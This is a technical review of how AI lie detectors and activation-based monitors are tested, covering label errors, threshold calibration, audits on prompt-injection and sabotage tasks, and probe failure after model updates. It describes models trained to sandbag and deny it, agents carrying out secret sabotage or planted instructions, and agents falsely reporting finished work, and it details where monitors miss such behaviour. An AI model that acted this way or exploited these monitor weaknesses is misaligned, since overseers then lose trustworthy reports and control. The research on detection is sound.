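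Ordinary mistakes in the answer key add to these problems. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) checked the questions about dangerous science in Liars' Bench, a collection of tests for lie detectors. A wrong answer to one of these questions counts as a lie if the model answers correctly when nobody mentions harm. A language model used as a checker disputed the answer key in 13% of the cases labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. The checker makes mistakes too, but manual spot checks of the questions found a similarly high error rate. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), published a month later, uses the same kind of case to compare probes.

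### Five workarounds

One workaround is to ignore intent and look for statements the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues call this promising because falsehoods are easier to produce than strategic deception, but they find that the same three problems still apply. A model can memorise a false answer, say false things in a story, or change its belief because of the prompt.

*Telling FIBS* takes this route and defines belief precisely enough for others to dispute the definition. A model counts as believing a statement if any of three conditions holds: the text it has read clearly establishes the statement, it reliably makes the statement once a pressure to say otherwise is removed, or it could not have done well in training without learning it. The training data rely mostly on the first condition, which anyone can check against the text. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the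 labels are wrong, taking Claude Fable 5's judgements as correct.

Labelling a statement as a lie is harder when the text doesn't show what the model believes. One of their test models had been trained to underperform at maths and deny it, and their probe separated its false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.63. The researchers argue that the model did not necessarily believe it had this goal when asked. They may well be right, since AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour, and they gathered other evidence too. But if testers can explain a low score by deciding afterwards that the model wasn't lying, almost no result would count as a failure of the detector. In an acceptance test, they have to settle what the model believes before anyone sees the scores.

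Labels can also come from the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is in little doubt. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for the models of 2025 but incomplete. It labels deception that the model doesn't write down as honesty, so the test can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of deceptive wording. Future models may also need to write down less of their reasoning.

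In their tests, Cooney and colleagues kept only lies for which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A language model that read this reasoning did far better than the probes, and they attribute part of its lead to this selection. They also argue that any test set of lies involves some circularity, because proving that a model is lying is itself a form of lie detection, so the set can contain only lies that some method already detects.

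A researcher might instead fine-tune a model to hold a known belief and hide it. Smith and colleagues were initially optimistic about this approach and still think it useful, but the researcher has to check whether the training instilled the belief, by the same methods as for any other model. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight models trained to misbehave and found limited evidence of the supposed beliefs in most of them. The creators of one family had written that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

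Cooney and colleagues therefore looked for behaviour that would follow from a belief. They trained some models to believe that the user was a woman and others that the user was a man, and trained all of them to deny knowing it. They set tasks unlike those in training, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Models built on one base model acted on the trained belief 60% of the time, and those built on a newer one did so 78% of the time. The tasks don't strictly require using the belief, so even a model that fully held it might not reach 100%. Such behaviour is better evidence than a confession, because the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, which had no hidden goal, wrongly confessed on four of 22 questions about its aims and training.

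A tester can also collect cases from real use, where agents' actions provide evidence of their beliefs. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about such research, but they expect these cases to be at least as hard to label, because there are more possible explanations for what the agent did. In 2025 they thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings. *Telling FIBS* cites several incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped their test environments, broke into outside systems or tried to mislead people. Real cases are therefore easier to find now, but labelling them still requires working out what the agents were trying to do.

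Finally, Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether a detector trained on simple lies will also catch strategic ones. They don't predict that it will fail, but they say a developer needs evidence before halting a deployment because of an alarm. Later results on models trained to hide a goal are mixed. Most detectors did badly in Cooney and colleagues' tests, but the newer probes in *Telling FIBS* did much better. Both results depend on the belief checks described above.

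### Beliefs and events

The argument is convincing for strategic deception, where none of the five workarounds has removed the difficulty, but it is much weaker for other targets. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of deception benchmarks, explains that strategic deception is harder to measure than false output because the tester must also show that the behaviour served a goal. Most of the difficulty disappears if the unsafe behaviour is defined without reference to goals or beliefs.

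Gao uses behavioural targets, such as whether an agent carried out a planted instruction or whether a model refused a request, and warns that predicting them is not evidence of hidden intent. An agent that sends money to an attacker is correctly labelled as having done so, whether or not it planned to. The agent may have thought the scenario was a game and might behave differently with real money. That would limit what the test can predict, but it wouldn't make the label wrong.

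Event targets have borderline cases too, such as when a model refuses half a request or an agent attempts the planted instruction and gets an error message. The tester can settle these by writing a rule before the test. Labels such as "harmful" or "high-stakes" need more judgement, but people who disagree about them can at least read the same text.

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as goal-directed, but its judge, a language model, decides whether an agent misrepresented facts it had been given, which is close to an event target. For example, an agent may claim to have downloaded a file after a tool call showed that the file doesn't exist. The judge agreed with the combined verdict of five people on 97 of 100 cases, and the disagreements mostly concerned information that the agent had left out. For MASK, which also requires a judgement about belief, automatic and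 manual labels agreed on 86.4% of 150 examples. The lower agreement is what one would expect if belief is harder to judge, but the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

Xu and colleagues also ran every task twice, once neutrally and once with an inducement such as a reward or a deadline. The inducement raised the misreporting rate by an average of 42 percentage points. This is good evidence that incentives influence the agents. But it doesn't show whether an agent in any particular run was lying or careless, so "misreporting" would be a safer label for the behaviour.

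An event target may leave out what the operator fears most. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, that they help auditors find bad behaviour, from a strong one, that they support confident claims about what a model believes. Labels based on behaviour may be enough for the weak hope. An operator who wants to stop unauthorised payments can therefore run an acceptance test now, but assurance that a model has no hidden goal requires labels that nobody yet knows how to produce reliably. Operators who want that assurance should not accept a detection rate for an easier target in its place.

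### Defining and recording labels

The target behaviour should be defined specifically enough for a third party to label the cases without asking the developer what the definition means. "The model is being deceptive" is too vague. A labeller could apply "The agent reports that a check passed when the log records a failure" using only the report and the log.

The name given to the detected behaviour should also match what the labels record. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that when examples of lying come from instructions to lie, the labels record the instruction and not the lie. In one control experiment, the researchers inserted responses that didn't state the value the model was asked about, so there was no difference in lying to detect, but the probes could still detect which instruction had come before. A tester who used such labels could claim that a probe detects instructions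 to deceive, but would need other evidence to claim that it detects lying.

At least two people should label each case independently, without seeing the monitor's score, and the tester should report how often their labels differed before they discussed the cases. Xu and colleagues report agreement with a combined verdict, which doesn't show how often the five annotators disagreed with one another. A sample of 100 also leaves a good deal of uncertainty, since 97 agreements give a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 99%.

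Cases that remain uncertain belong in a separate class. Ren and colleagues classify evasive answers, and cases where the model shows no consistent belief, separately from lies. *Telling FIBS* includes a test in which a judge rated answers to politically sensitive questions from 0 to 100 for falsehood, and only those below 10 or above 90 were used. This gives cleaner labels, but a deployed monitor will also have to handle the cases in between, so a tester should score them too and report how much they could change the result.

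Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 clearly unsafe cases and flags 8 of 20 uncertain ones. Without the uncertain cases, its detection rate is 80%. If only the 12 uncertain cases it didn't flag were unsafe, the rate would be 80 out of 112, or 71%. If only the 8 it flagged were unsafe, the rate would be 88 out of 108, or 81%. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates similar best and worst cases for medical models tested against imperfect labels. If the pass criterion were 75%, whether this monitor passed would depend on the uncertain cases, and the tester should report the result as inconclusive.

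### How wrong labels distort the false-alarm rate

Wrong labels do the most damage among the safe cases. Let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of "safe" cases that are really unsafe, $F$ the monitor's true false-alarm rate and $D$ its detection rate. If the mislabelled cases are as easy to detect as other unsafe ones, the measured false-alarm rate is

$$F_{\text{measured}} = (1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon D.$$

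If 50 of 1,000 cases labelled safe are really unsafe, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate will flag, on average, 9.5 of the 950 safe cases and 40 of the 50 unsafe ones. The measured false-alarm rate will be about 5% (49.5 out of 1,000) instead of the true 1%, because about four fifths of the apparent false alarms are unsafe cases that the monitor correctly flagged.

A tester who sees the 5% will probably raise the threshold until the measured rate falls to 1%. At most 10 of the 1,000 cases can then raise an alarm, so however good the probe is, the monitor can catch no more than 10 of the 50 mislabelled ones, or 20%.

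| Share of "safe" labels that are wrong | Measured false-alarm rate (true rate 1%, detection 80%) | Highest possible detection when the measured rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 100% |
| 0.74% | 1.6% | 100% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 20% |
| 13% | 11.3% | 8% |

The 0.74% is the estimate from *Telling FIBS*, applied to the safe cases alone, and the 13% is the share of honest cases that Cooney and colleagues' checker disputed. In the two-normal model with $d = 2.5$ and 5% wrong labels, a threshold set for a measured false-alarm rate of 1% has a true rate of about 0.04%. It catches 19% of unsafe cases, compared with 57% when the labels are correct. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) describes the same effect in classifiers designed to limit one kind of error. Wrong labels push that error far below its limit and make the other very common.

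Wrong labels can also affect small calibration sets. If 5% of labels are wrong, a set of 59 units labelled safe has a 95% chance of containing at least one unsafe unit. The threshold is the highest score in the set, so a single mislabelled attack may determine it.

The same error among the unsafe cases has a much smaller effect. If 5% of them are actually safe, the measured detection rate falls from 80% to 76%.

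These figures change if the mislabelled cases are unusual. Labellers may have missed them because they are subtle, and the monitor may miss them too. In the example with 1,000 cases, the measured false-alarm rate would be 0.95% if the monitor caught none of the 50 mislabelled cases and 5.95% if it caught them all.

Rereading only the "safe" cases that raised alarms corrects the false-alarm rate but can inflate the detection rate. Removing the 40 mislabelled cases found this way brings the measured false-alarm rate back to about 1%. If the tester then adds them to 200 unsafe cases, of which the monitor had caught 160, the detection rate rises from 80% to 83%, because the 10 mislabelled cases that the monitor missed are still labelled safe. Labellers should therefore also reread a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm, without being told which cases raised one, and the tester should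 use that sample to estimate how many unsafe cases remain.

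## Measured detection rates on running open-weight models

Labels based on events let a tester measure a monitor on the monitored model's own behaviour. The model may have to attempt hundreds of tasks before it misbehaves often enough to measure a detection rate. Such tests also require access to activations, so outside researchers run them on open-weight models. Gao's October 2026 audit covers four settings and is especially informative because its protocol left little room to adjust a monitor after seeing the results.

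### Gao's protocol

In the AgentDojo setting, for example, an agent reads data that contains planted instructions. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. Just after it had read a planted instruction, and before it took its next action, the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry out the instruction.

The agent attempted each case ten times with different random seeds. Attempts at the same task share most of their text, so a probe trained on some of them might recognise the others. Gao therefore kept all cases with the same user task in one group, with 345 cases for training, 119 for setting thresholds and 119 for testing. Gao also replaced the marker that identified each case with a single marker shared by all cases, so that the probe could not use it as a clue.

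The probe read layer 14 at the last token of the request. A secondary version averaged the activations over the whole request. Gao fixed these choices in advance, without using calibration or test results to choose a layer, token or feature. The thresholds came from applying the order-statistic method to the score of each safe calibration case's highest-scoring safe attempt. With 100 cases, the threshold was the second-highest score for a 5% false-alarm limit and the fifth-highest for a 10% limit.

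Gao then used the test cases once. Of 1,190 test runs, 25 failed to finish, and Gao kept them in the record and did not rerun them. Only 602 runs, from 82 cases, were eligible for scoring at the point where the monitor reads. The agent made at least one safe attempt in 75 of those cases, at least one unsafe attempt in 38, and both in 31.

On the training cases, the activation probe did slightly worse than a text-based monitor (AUROC 0.892 against 0.902). This gave Gao reason to expect a poor result, but Gao ran the planned test without first trying other layers.

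### Results in four settings

Only the setting that uses the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues has labels that describe the input text, so the model doesn't have to do anything. In the refusal setting, the monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, and it does so before the model writes its first token. In AgentDojo, it predicts whether the agent will follow the planted instruction. In ST-WebAgentBench, Qwen2.5-7B carries out tasks in SuiteCRM, business software it uses through a web browser. The monitor reads the model's activations before each action and predicts whether the task will fail.

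In each setting, Gao compared a text-only monitor, an activation-only monitor, and one that combines the two. The percentages below are the rates on test cases, with thresholds set on separate safe cases.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% limit | Detection, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Detection, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 38% | 5.0% | 67% |
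| | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
| | Both | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61% | 11.8% | 74% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
| | Both | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5% | 20.0% | 58% |
| | Activations, last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| | Both | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
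| | Activations, averaged | 0.922 (single runs) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Browser tasks | Text | 0.850 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |
| | Activations | 0.874 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |
| | Both | 0.871 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

No monitor reached the 80% detection rate that Gao had required at both limits. The refusal monitors came close at the 10% limit, whereas the AgentDojo monitors caught almost nothing at the 5% limit.

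Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in the published refusal test set also appeared in the training set, and corrected for this by excluding them. On the remaining 762, the combined monitor caught 71% of refusals at the 5% limit and 77% at the 10% limit, so the overlap had made little difference.

### An AUROC of 0.92 and no detections

The secondary AgentDojo monitor, which averaged activations over the request, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. Both numbers are correct, because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds and the detection count reflects only one.

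The AUROC compares single runs, but the alarm rates apply to whole cases, and a case causes a false alarm if any of its safe runs crosses the threshold. By the time the monitor takes its reading, the agent has read almost the same text in every run of a case, so the runs' scores are probably similar. A monitor can therefore rank runs of dangerous-looking cases above runs of harmless-looking ones without being able to tell which run of a given case will go wrong. In 31 of the 38 unsafe cases, at least one run was safe.

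The threshold also seems to have been too high for the test cases. Even at the 10% setting, the averaged monitor flagged none of the 75 safe cases and only 4 of the 38 unsafe ones. If the calibration and test cases came from the same population, a threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 scores would produce no false alarms in 75 cases about 6% of the time, so the high threshold may have been due to chance. A monitor with a true detection rate of up to 9% could also plausibly catch none of 38 unsafe cases.

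The primary monitor, which read the last token, caught 2 of 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting, with no false alarms. At the 10% setting it caught 20, but it also flagged 14 of the 75 safe cases (18.7%). Gao calculated that so many false alarms would occur only 0.17% of the time if the calibration cases had been representative.

Only 3 of the 100 safe calibration cases scored in the narrow band between the two thresholds, compared with 14 of the 75 safe test cases and 18 of the 38 unsafe test cases. A small change in the threshold within this band therefore determines whether the monitor catches almost none of the attacks or about half of them.

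Results also varied widely by kind of task, which the average rates don't show. At the 5% setting, the main monitors caught attacks only in the Slack tasks, which involve workplace messaging. The text monitor's two false alarms were also in Slack tasks, so its false-alarm rate was 14% there and 2.7% overall.

Treating ten attempts as one case suits a system that may retry a task up to ten times, but most agents attempt a task once. Gao therefore recalculated the results with fewer attempts per case, recalibrating the thresholds each time.

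| Attempts per case | Unsafe cases | Text monitor's detection, 5% limit | Combined monitor's detection, 5% limit | Combined monitor's detection, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 36% | 14% | 64% |
| 3 | 31 | 19% | 0% | 71% |
| 5 | 33 | 9% | 3% | 67% |
| 10 | 38 | 5% | 3% | 58% |

The text monitor did considerably better at the 5% limit with one attempt, although 36% is only 5 of 14 cases. The results in the first row also depend on which of the ten attempts Gao used. Across all ten choices, the combined monitor's detection at the 10% limit ranged from 0% to 96%. These figures are too unstable to predict how the monitor would perform on an agent that tries each task once.

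### Three causes of failure

Gao separates three causes that each need a different remedy: too few safe cases to set a threshold, poor separation in the tail of the scores, and a mismatch between calibration and test cases.

The browser setting failed because it had too few safe cases. False alarms were counted per task template, and the calibration set had only 23 safe templates, while certifying a 10% false-alarm limit requires 29 and a 5% limit requires 59. Even with the threshold at the highest of the 23 scores, the true false-alarm rate would have exceeded 10% with probability $0.9^{23}$, or about 9%. The accepted risk was 5%, so the monitor abstained. The 23 templates were enough to certify a limit of about 12%, but Gao had not planned for one. More readings from the same templates would not have helped. The test runs produced 2,237 readings, but from only 173 valid runs and 28 safe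 templates.

A small calibration set can also lower the detection rate of a monitor that does get a threshold. The high-stakes setting had 69 safe units, so the threshold for the 5% limit was the highest safe score. At that threshold, the combined monitor caught 64%, with an actual false-alarm rate of only 0.7%. At the threshold for the 10% limit, it caught 74%, with an actual false-alarm rate of 2.3%. It would therefore have caught at least 74% at an actual rate of 5%, so some of its apparent weakness came from certifying a threshold with few cases.

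Poor separation in the tail is harder to fix. In the refusal experiment, Gao had 372 safe calibration requests and tried a less cautious threshold without a guarantee. The activation monitor's detection rose to 81% at the 10% false-alarm setting, with 11.4% false alarms, but only to 75% at the 5% setting. Too many ordinary requests scored as high as the refused ones, and more calibration data can't change that. A probe trained for the low-false-alarm range had helped at 10%, but a version for 5% reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

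A high AUROC can hide this problem even more. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for misleading reports by agents that had run into trouble, such as an agent that claimed to have deleted emails when it had deleted none. They replayed other models' runs through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained probes on its activations, so this isn't a live-model test. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm threshold and 18.9% at 1%. The two-normal model predicts 79% and 71%.

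Mismatch explains the AgentDojo monitor's 18.7% false alarm rate. Calibrating on tidier text than users write can also raise false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors using harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then tested the detectors on messages from real users. The false alarm rate exceeded its target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. One detector with a 5% target gave false alarms on 11.6% to 27.2% of real messages, depending on the model, because the Dolly prompts scored lower than the real messages.

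The calibration set had only 200 prompts, but chance would typically move the rate by just 1.5 percentage points or so. Thresholds set on one collection of real messages carried over better to another, though not exactly. An operator should therefore calibrate on the traffic the monitor will see, even if a curated collection is cleaner and easier to get.

The threshold can also be wrong because the code calculates it from different scores than the monitor uses. Cooney and colleagues found this in the released code for a well-known deception probe from 2025. The probe scored each response by averaging its token scores, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all responses. When they recalculated the threshold from the averages, the same probe's detection rate on one test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

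### What activations added to text

The benefit of activations varied across Gao's settings. The table shows the combined monitor's gain in detection rate over the text monitor, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Setting | Gain at the 5% limit | Gain at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | +26 (15 to 43) | +8 (−2 to 22) |
| Refusals | +11 (8 to 14) | +4 (1 to 7) |
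| Refusals, unseen requests only | +8 (5 to 12) | +3 (1 to 6) |
| AgentDojo | −3 (−8 to 0) | 0 |

Activations clearly helped to predict refusals and to detect high-stakes inputs at the 5% limit. For refusals, the activation monitor did as well alone as combined with text. For high-stakes inputs, only the combination showed a clear gain over text. Activations alone gained 12 points, but the interval included zero.

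The large gain on high-stakes inputs was measured against a weak text monitor that used only simple features of the wording. McKenzie and colleagues had already found that prompted large language models outperformed their probes on this data. In the refusal setting, the text monitor also used three forecasts from Qwen-14B, a larger model asked to predict what would happen, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that activations are useful.

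AgentDojo's text monitor had similar forecasts, word statistics and information about the task. At the 10% setting, the text monitor and the combined monitor made the same decisions on all 38 unsafe cases. In the browser setting, adding activations raised AUROC by 0.02, but the interval included zero.

A probe that only matches such a text monitor may still be worth using because it uses less compute. Reading the layer's activations caused no measurable delay when the AgentDojo agent handled one request at a time, and slowed it by 0.067% when it handled eight at a time. Gao did not measure the burden of running the probe itself, reviewing alarms or blocking harmless actions, so he draws no conclusion about which monitor an operator should prefer.

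### Limits of the audit

Gao is the only author. Others can use the published materials to recompute the results from saved scores, but not to repeat the runs. The high-stakes and refusal analyses are retrospective. The AgentDojo and browser tests followed plans fixed in advance, but both fell slightly short of their planned minimums, with 38 unsafe cases instead of 40 for AgentDojo and 28 safe templates instead of 29 for the browser test. Gao reported the shortfalls and did not add cases.

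Two extra unsafe cases would hardly have changed the AgentDojo result. A more serious limit is that the agent tests used one small model, one layer and, in AgentDojo, one kind of attack on four groups of tasks. The audit is good evidence that a high AUROC alone does not justify relying on an alarm, but it is too narrow to give a reliable estimate of how often activation monitors fail.

### Larger open-weight models

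Results on larger models are better, but few use a threshold set on separate data. *Telling FIBS* reports tests on three agents: Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3 Ultra (550 billion parameters) and Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion). In the SHADE-Arena test, each agent did an ordinary task, and in half the runs its instructions also gave it a secret side task, such as sending $5,000 to a particular account. After each step, the researchers added a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested, followed by a prewritten answer, and read the agent's activations over that answer.

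At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for each agent flagged 73.0% of steps after the sabotage began on Qwen3.5, 45.6% on Nemotron-3 and 64.5% on Kimi K3. These rates are somewhat optimistic because the thresholds were set on the same safe steps used for scoring, which hides any calibration mismatch. The same probe was best on Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, but it flagged only 29.1% of these steps on Nemotron-3.

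The 1% false-alarm rate also applies to single steps. Runs on Qwen3.5 averaged about 31 steps, so between 1% and about 31% of safe runs could have a false alarm, depending on how alarms cluster. One alarm is enough to catch a sabotaged run, so the share of sabotaged runs caught may be higher than the share of steps caught.

Whether probes or text monitors detect more depends on the false-alarm rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, GPT-6.1 Sol had a detection rate of 65.1% on Kimi K3, slightly higher than the best probe. In all other cases, the two text monitors in the table below had no usable threshold at 1%, because they gave their highest score to more than 1% of safe steps. At 5%, a text monitor also led on Nemotron-3.

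| Agent | Best probe, 5% false alarms | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.6% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 78.9% | 88.9% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 89.2% | 85.0% | 92.0% |

The text monitors' figures count a refusal to judge a step as an alarm. The agent was also processing its instructions, including the side task, when the probes read its activations, but the text monitors were not given those instructions. Some of the probes' success may therefore come from the instructions. Detecting them would not be enough, though, because steps before the sabotage began counted as safe.

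Two other tests in *Telling FIBS* are closer to acceptance tests because they used thresholds set on separate data. The researchers set the thresholds to give a 5% false-alarm rate on honest examples held out from the probes' training data.

In one test, models answered politically sensitive questions on which Chinese models often make false statements without being instructed to. On the four Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more, two of the four types of probe flagged 86% to 100% of false answers and at most 4% of truthful ones. On Kimi K3, two types flagged every false answer and no truthful ones, but a simple linear probe flagged only 17% of false answers. These results cover only clear-cut answers, and the truthful ones came from as few as two questions per model.

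In the other test, a misleading hint led the model to change an answer it had given consistently. The most complex type of probe caught 53% to 97% of these changed answers, with 0% to 7% false alarms, on every model except Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, which use the fewest parameters per token. On those two models, this probe and another complex one gave false alarms on 20% to 97% of honest answers. If probes generally work better on larger models, Gao's results on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters may underestimate how well probes work on current models.

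Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 31 open-weight models, with up to a trillion parameters, that were told to lie. They set the thresholds so that 1% of ordinary text would trigger an alarm. Detectors generally did better on more capable models. But on models trained to hide a belief, one of the probes had an AUROC of 0.75 and a balanced accuracy (the average of its detection rate and its success rate on honest answers) of only 0.52, where chance is 0.50.

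This can happen even with a well-calibrated threshold, and here the separation between safe and unsafe scores was too small for a 1% limit on false alarms. In the two-normal model, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.75 catches only about 8% of unsafe cases at that limit, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54.

Instructed lies can also be much easier to detect than spontaneous ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 for prompted deception in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but 0.53 to 0.72 when nothing in the prompt asked for it. Training the detector on the model's own text helped with spontaneous deception, especially on the larger model, where the AUROC still reached only 0.72. A detection rate measured on agents with secret instructions may therefore be too high for agents that misbehave unprompted. These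 tests also don't measure how well a monitor works against a model or user trying to avoid detection.

### Separation inside a model and its behaviour

Google's Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS) checks a model once before use and raises no alarms on individual requests, so it isn't an activation monitor. But it relies on the same assumption, that a clear difference between harmful and harmless content in a model's activations is evidence about the model's safety.

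Google's *ams scanner*, the tool's documentation, describes the method. The scanner runs 16 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through the model for each concept it checks. It finds the direction between the two groups' average activations and calculates

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the groups' mean scores along that direction and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread within a group. This is the distance $d$ from the two-normal model. A separation above 3.5 passes, one between 2.0 and 3.5 produces a warning, and anything lower is critical.

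Google's April 2026 launch announcement, *Introducing AMS*, says the scanner can check in 10 to 40 seconds whether a downloaded model is safe to run. It reports separations of 3.8 to 8.4 for models with normal safety training and 1.1 to 1.3 for "uncensored" versions, which have been retrained to stop refusing.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), a later paper, is much more cautious. It measured how often each of 14 models complied with 20 harmful prompts and compared this with the separation. Models with greater separation tended to comply less, with a correlation of −0.546 ($p$ = 0.043). Separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance. With only 14 models, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about −0.84 to −0.02. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.423, and not statistically significant.

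The researchers also set the thresholds on 13 models at a time and classified the one left out. They classified 10 of the 14 models correctly, or 71%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 92%. The measurements were noisy, with a median confidence interval 3.4 units wide. An interval of that width centred on 3.5 would cover all three verdicts.

An "uncensored" model called DarkIdol shows why the relationship is loose. The first preprint, *AMS* (2026), reported that it had unexpectedly passed and suggested that it might have been mislabelled. The later paper rules this out, since DarkIdol complied with 97% of harmful requests despite a separation of 5.45. Its activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests, but it no longer refused the harmful ones. The researchers conclude that activations alone can't reveal this kind of modification.

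A probe that detects harmful requests needs the model to represent them differently from harmless ones, but doesn't need the model to act on that difference, so it might still work on a model like DarkIdol. The operator would have to test this, because other modifications to the models shrank the difference or changed its direction.

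## Repeat tests after the model is changed

An acceptance test covers only one version of a model, but developers often compress models to run them more cheaply, train them further or replace them with new releases. Any of these changes can alter the activations a monitor reads. The probe may then rank unsafe cases less reliably, or all the scores may shift up or down while the threshold stays the same. Researchers call a monitor that an update has broken "stale". AUROC can reveal poor ranking but not a misplaced threshold, so a retest has to check for both.

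### How often an update damages a probe

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged to updated versions of those models. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. The June study made 2,520 comparisons across 12 kinds of update, six layers and five training samples.

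| Update | What it does | Comparisons | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Stores the model's numbers with fewer bits | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | Leaves the weights alone and trains a small add-on that adjusts what the layers compute | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | Folds the trained add-on permanently into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
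| QLoRA | Trains a LoRA add-on on a quantised model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the add-on made almost no difference, which suggests that the damage comes from the training rather than from how the operator runs the model.

The 1,680 comparisons for the three kinds of fine-tuning come from only eight trained add-ons, four for each model, which Duan reused across monitors, layers and training samples, so the percentages are a poor estimate of how often a new fine-tune will damage a monitor. The contrast with quantisation is better supported, because it holds in both models and remains large if the cut-off for a big drop is 0.03 or 0.07 instead of 0.05.

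Large drops were also much more common for some monitors than others, occurring in 57% of comparisons for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests that deserve refusal. Some of the add-ons were trained to remove personal information, which may partly explain the 57% figure. But retraining a behaviour doesn't always damage the probe for it, since the refusal probes held up well after safety training.

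The information usually survived the update. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried a cheaper repair, called realignment, that needs no new labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix $A$ that turns the new activations back into something close to the old ones. The old probe then scores a new activation $x'$ as

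$$s = w^\top A x' + b.$$

Of 216 comparisons, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. Realignment failed when Duan shuffled the pairs of activations, so it depends on matching the old activations correctly to the new ones.

The standard for calling a probe "repaired" was lenient, though. A probe qualified if it regained half of its lost AUROC or ended above 0.70. In the two-normal model, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.70 catches only 6% of unsafe cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. The results were much better than the standard required. For example, the probes for personal information returned to their original AUROC of about 0.86.

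### How the threshold can fail while AUROC stays the same

Suppose a monitor from the two-normal model has $d = 2.5$ and a threshold of 2.326, which gives 1% false alarms. If an update adds 1 to every score, the ranking of cases stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change, but many more scores exceed the threshold.

| Effect of the update on every score | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
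| None | 0.96 | 1.0% | 57% |
| Adds 1 | 0.96 | 9.2% | 88% |
| Subtracts 1 | 0.96 | 0.04% | 20% |
| Multiplies by 1.5 | 0.96 | 6.0% | 83% |

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) looked for this effect in 16 public model updates. For each update, they trained a linear probe on the earlier model to detect harmful prompts, set its threshold for 1% false alarms, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the later model. They also tested two of the updates on a second data set, for a total of 18 tests. To reduce the influence of chance, they randomly split the safe prompts 1,000 times into one part for setting the threshold and another for measuring false alarms.

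The worst case was the update from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version, which raised the false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. The same update lowered AUROC by 0.0058, the largest AUROC change in any of the 18 tests. Shire and Kim applied Duan's criteria to all 18, and none counted as stale.

| Update | False alarms, after ÷ before | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
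|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% | 68% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% | 57% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both chat | 2.3 | 77% | 84% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
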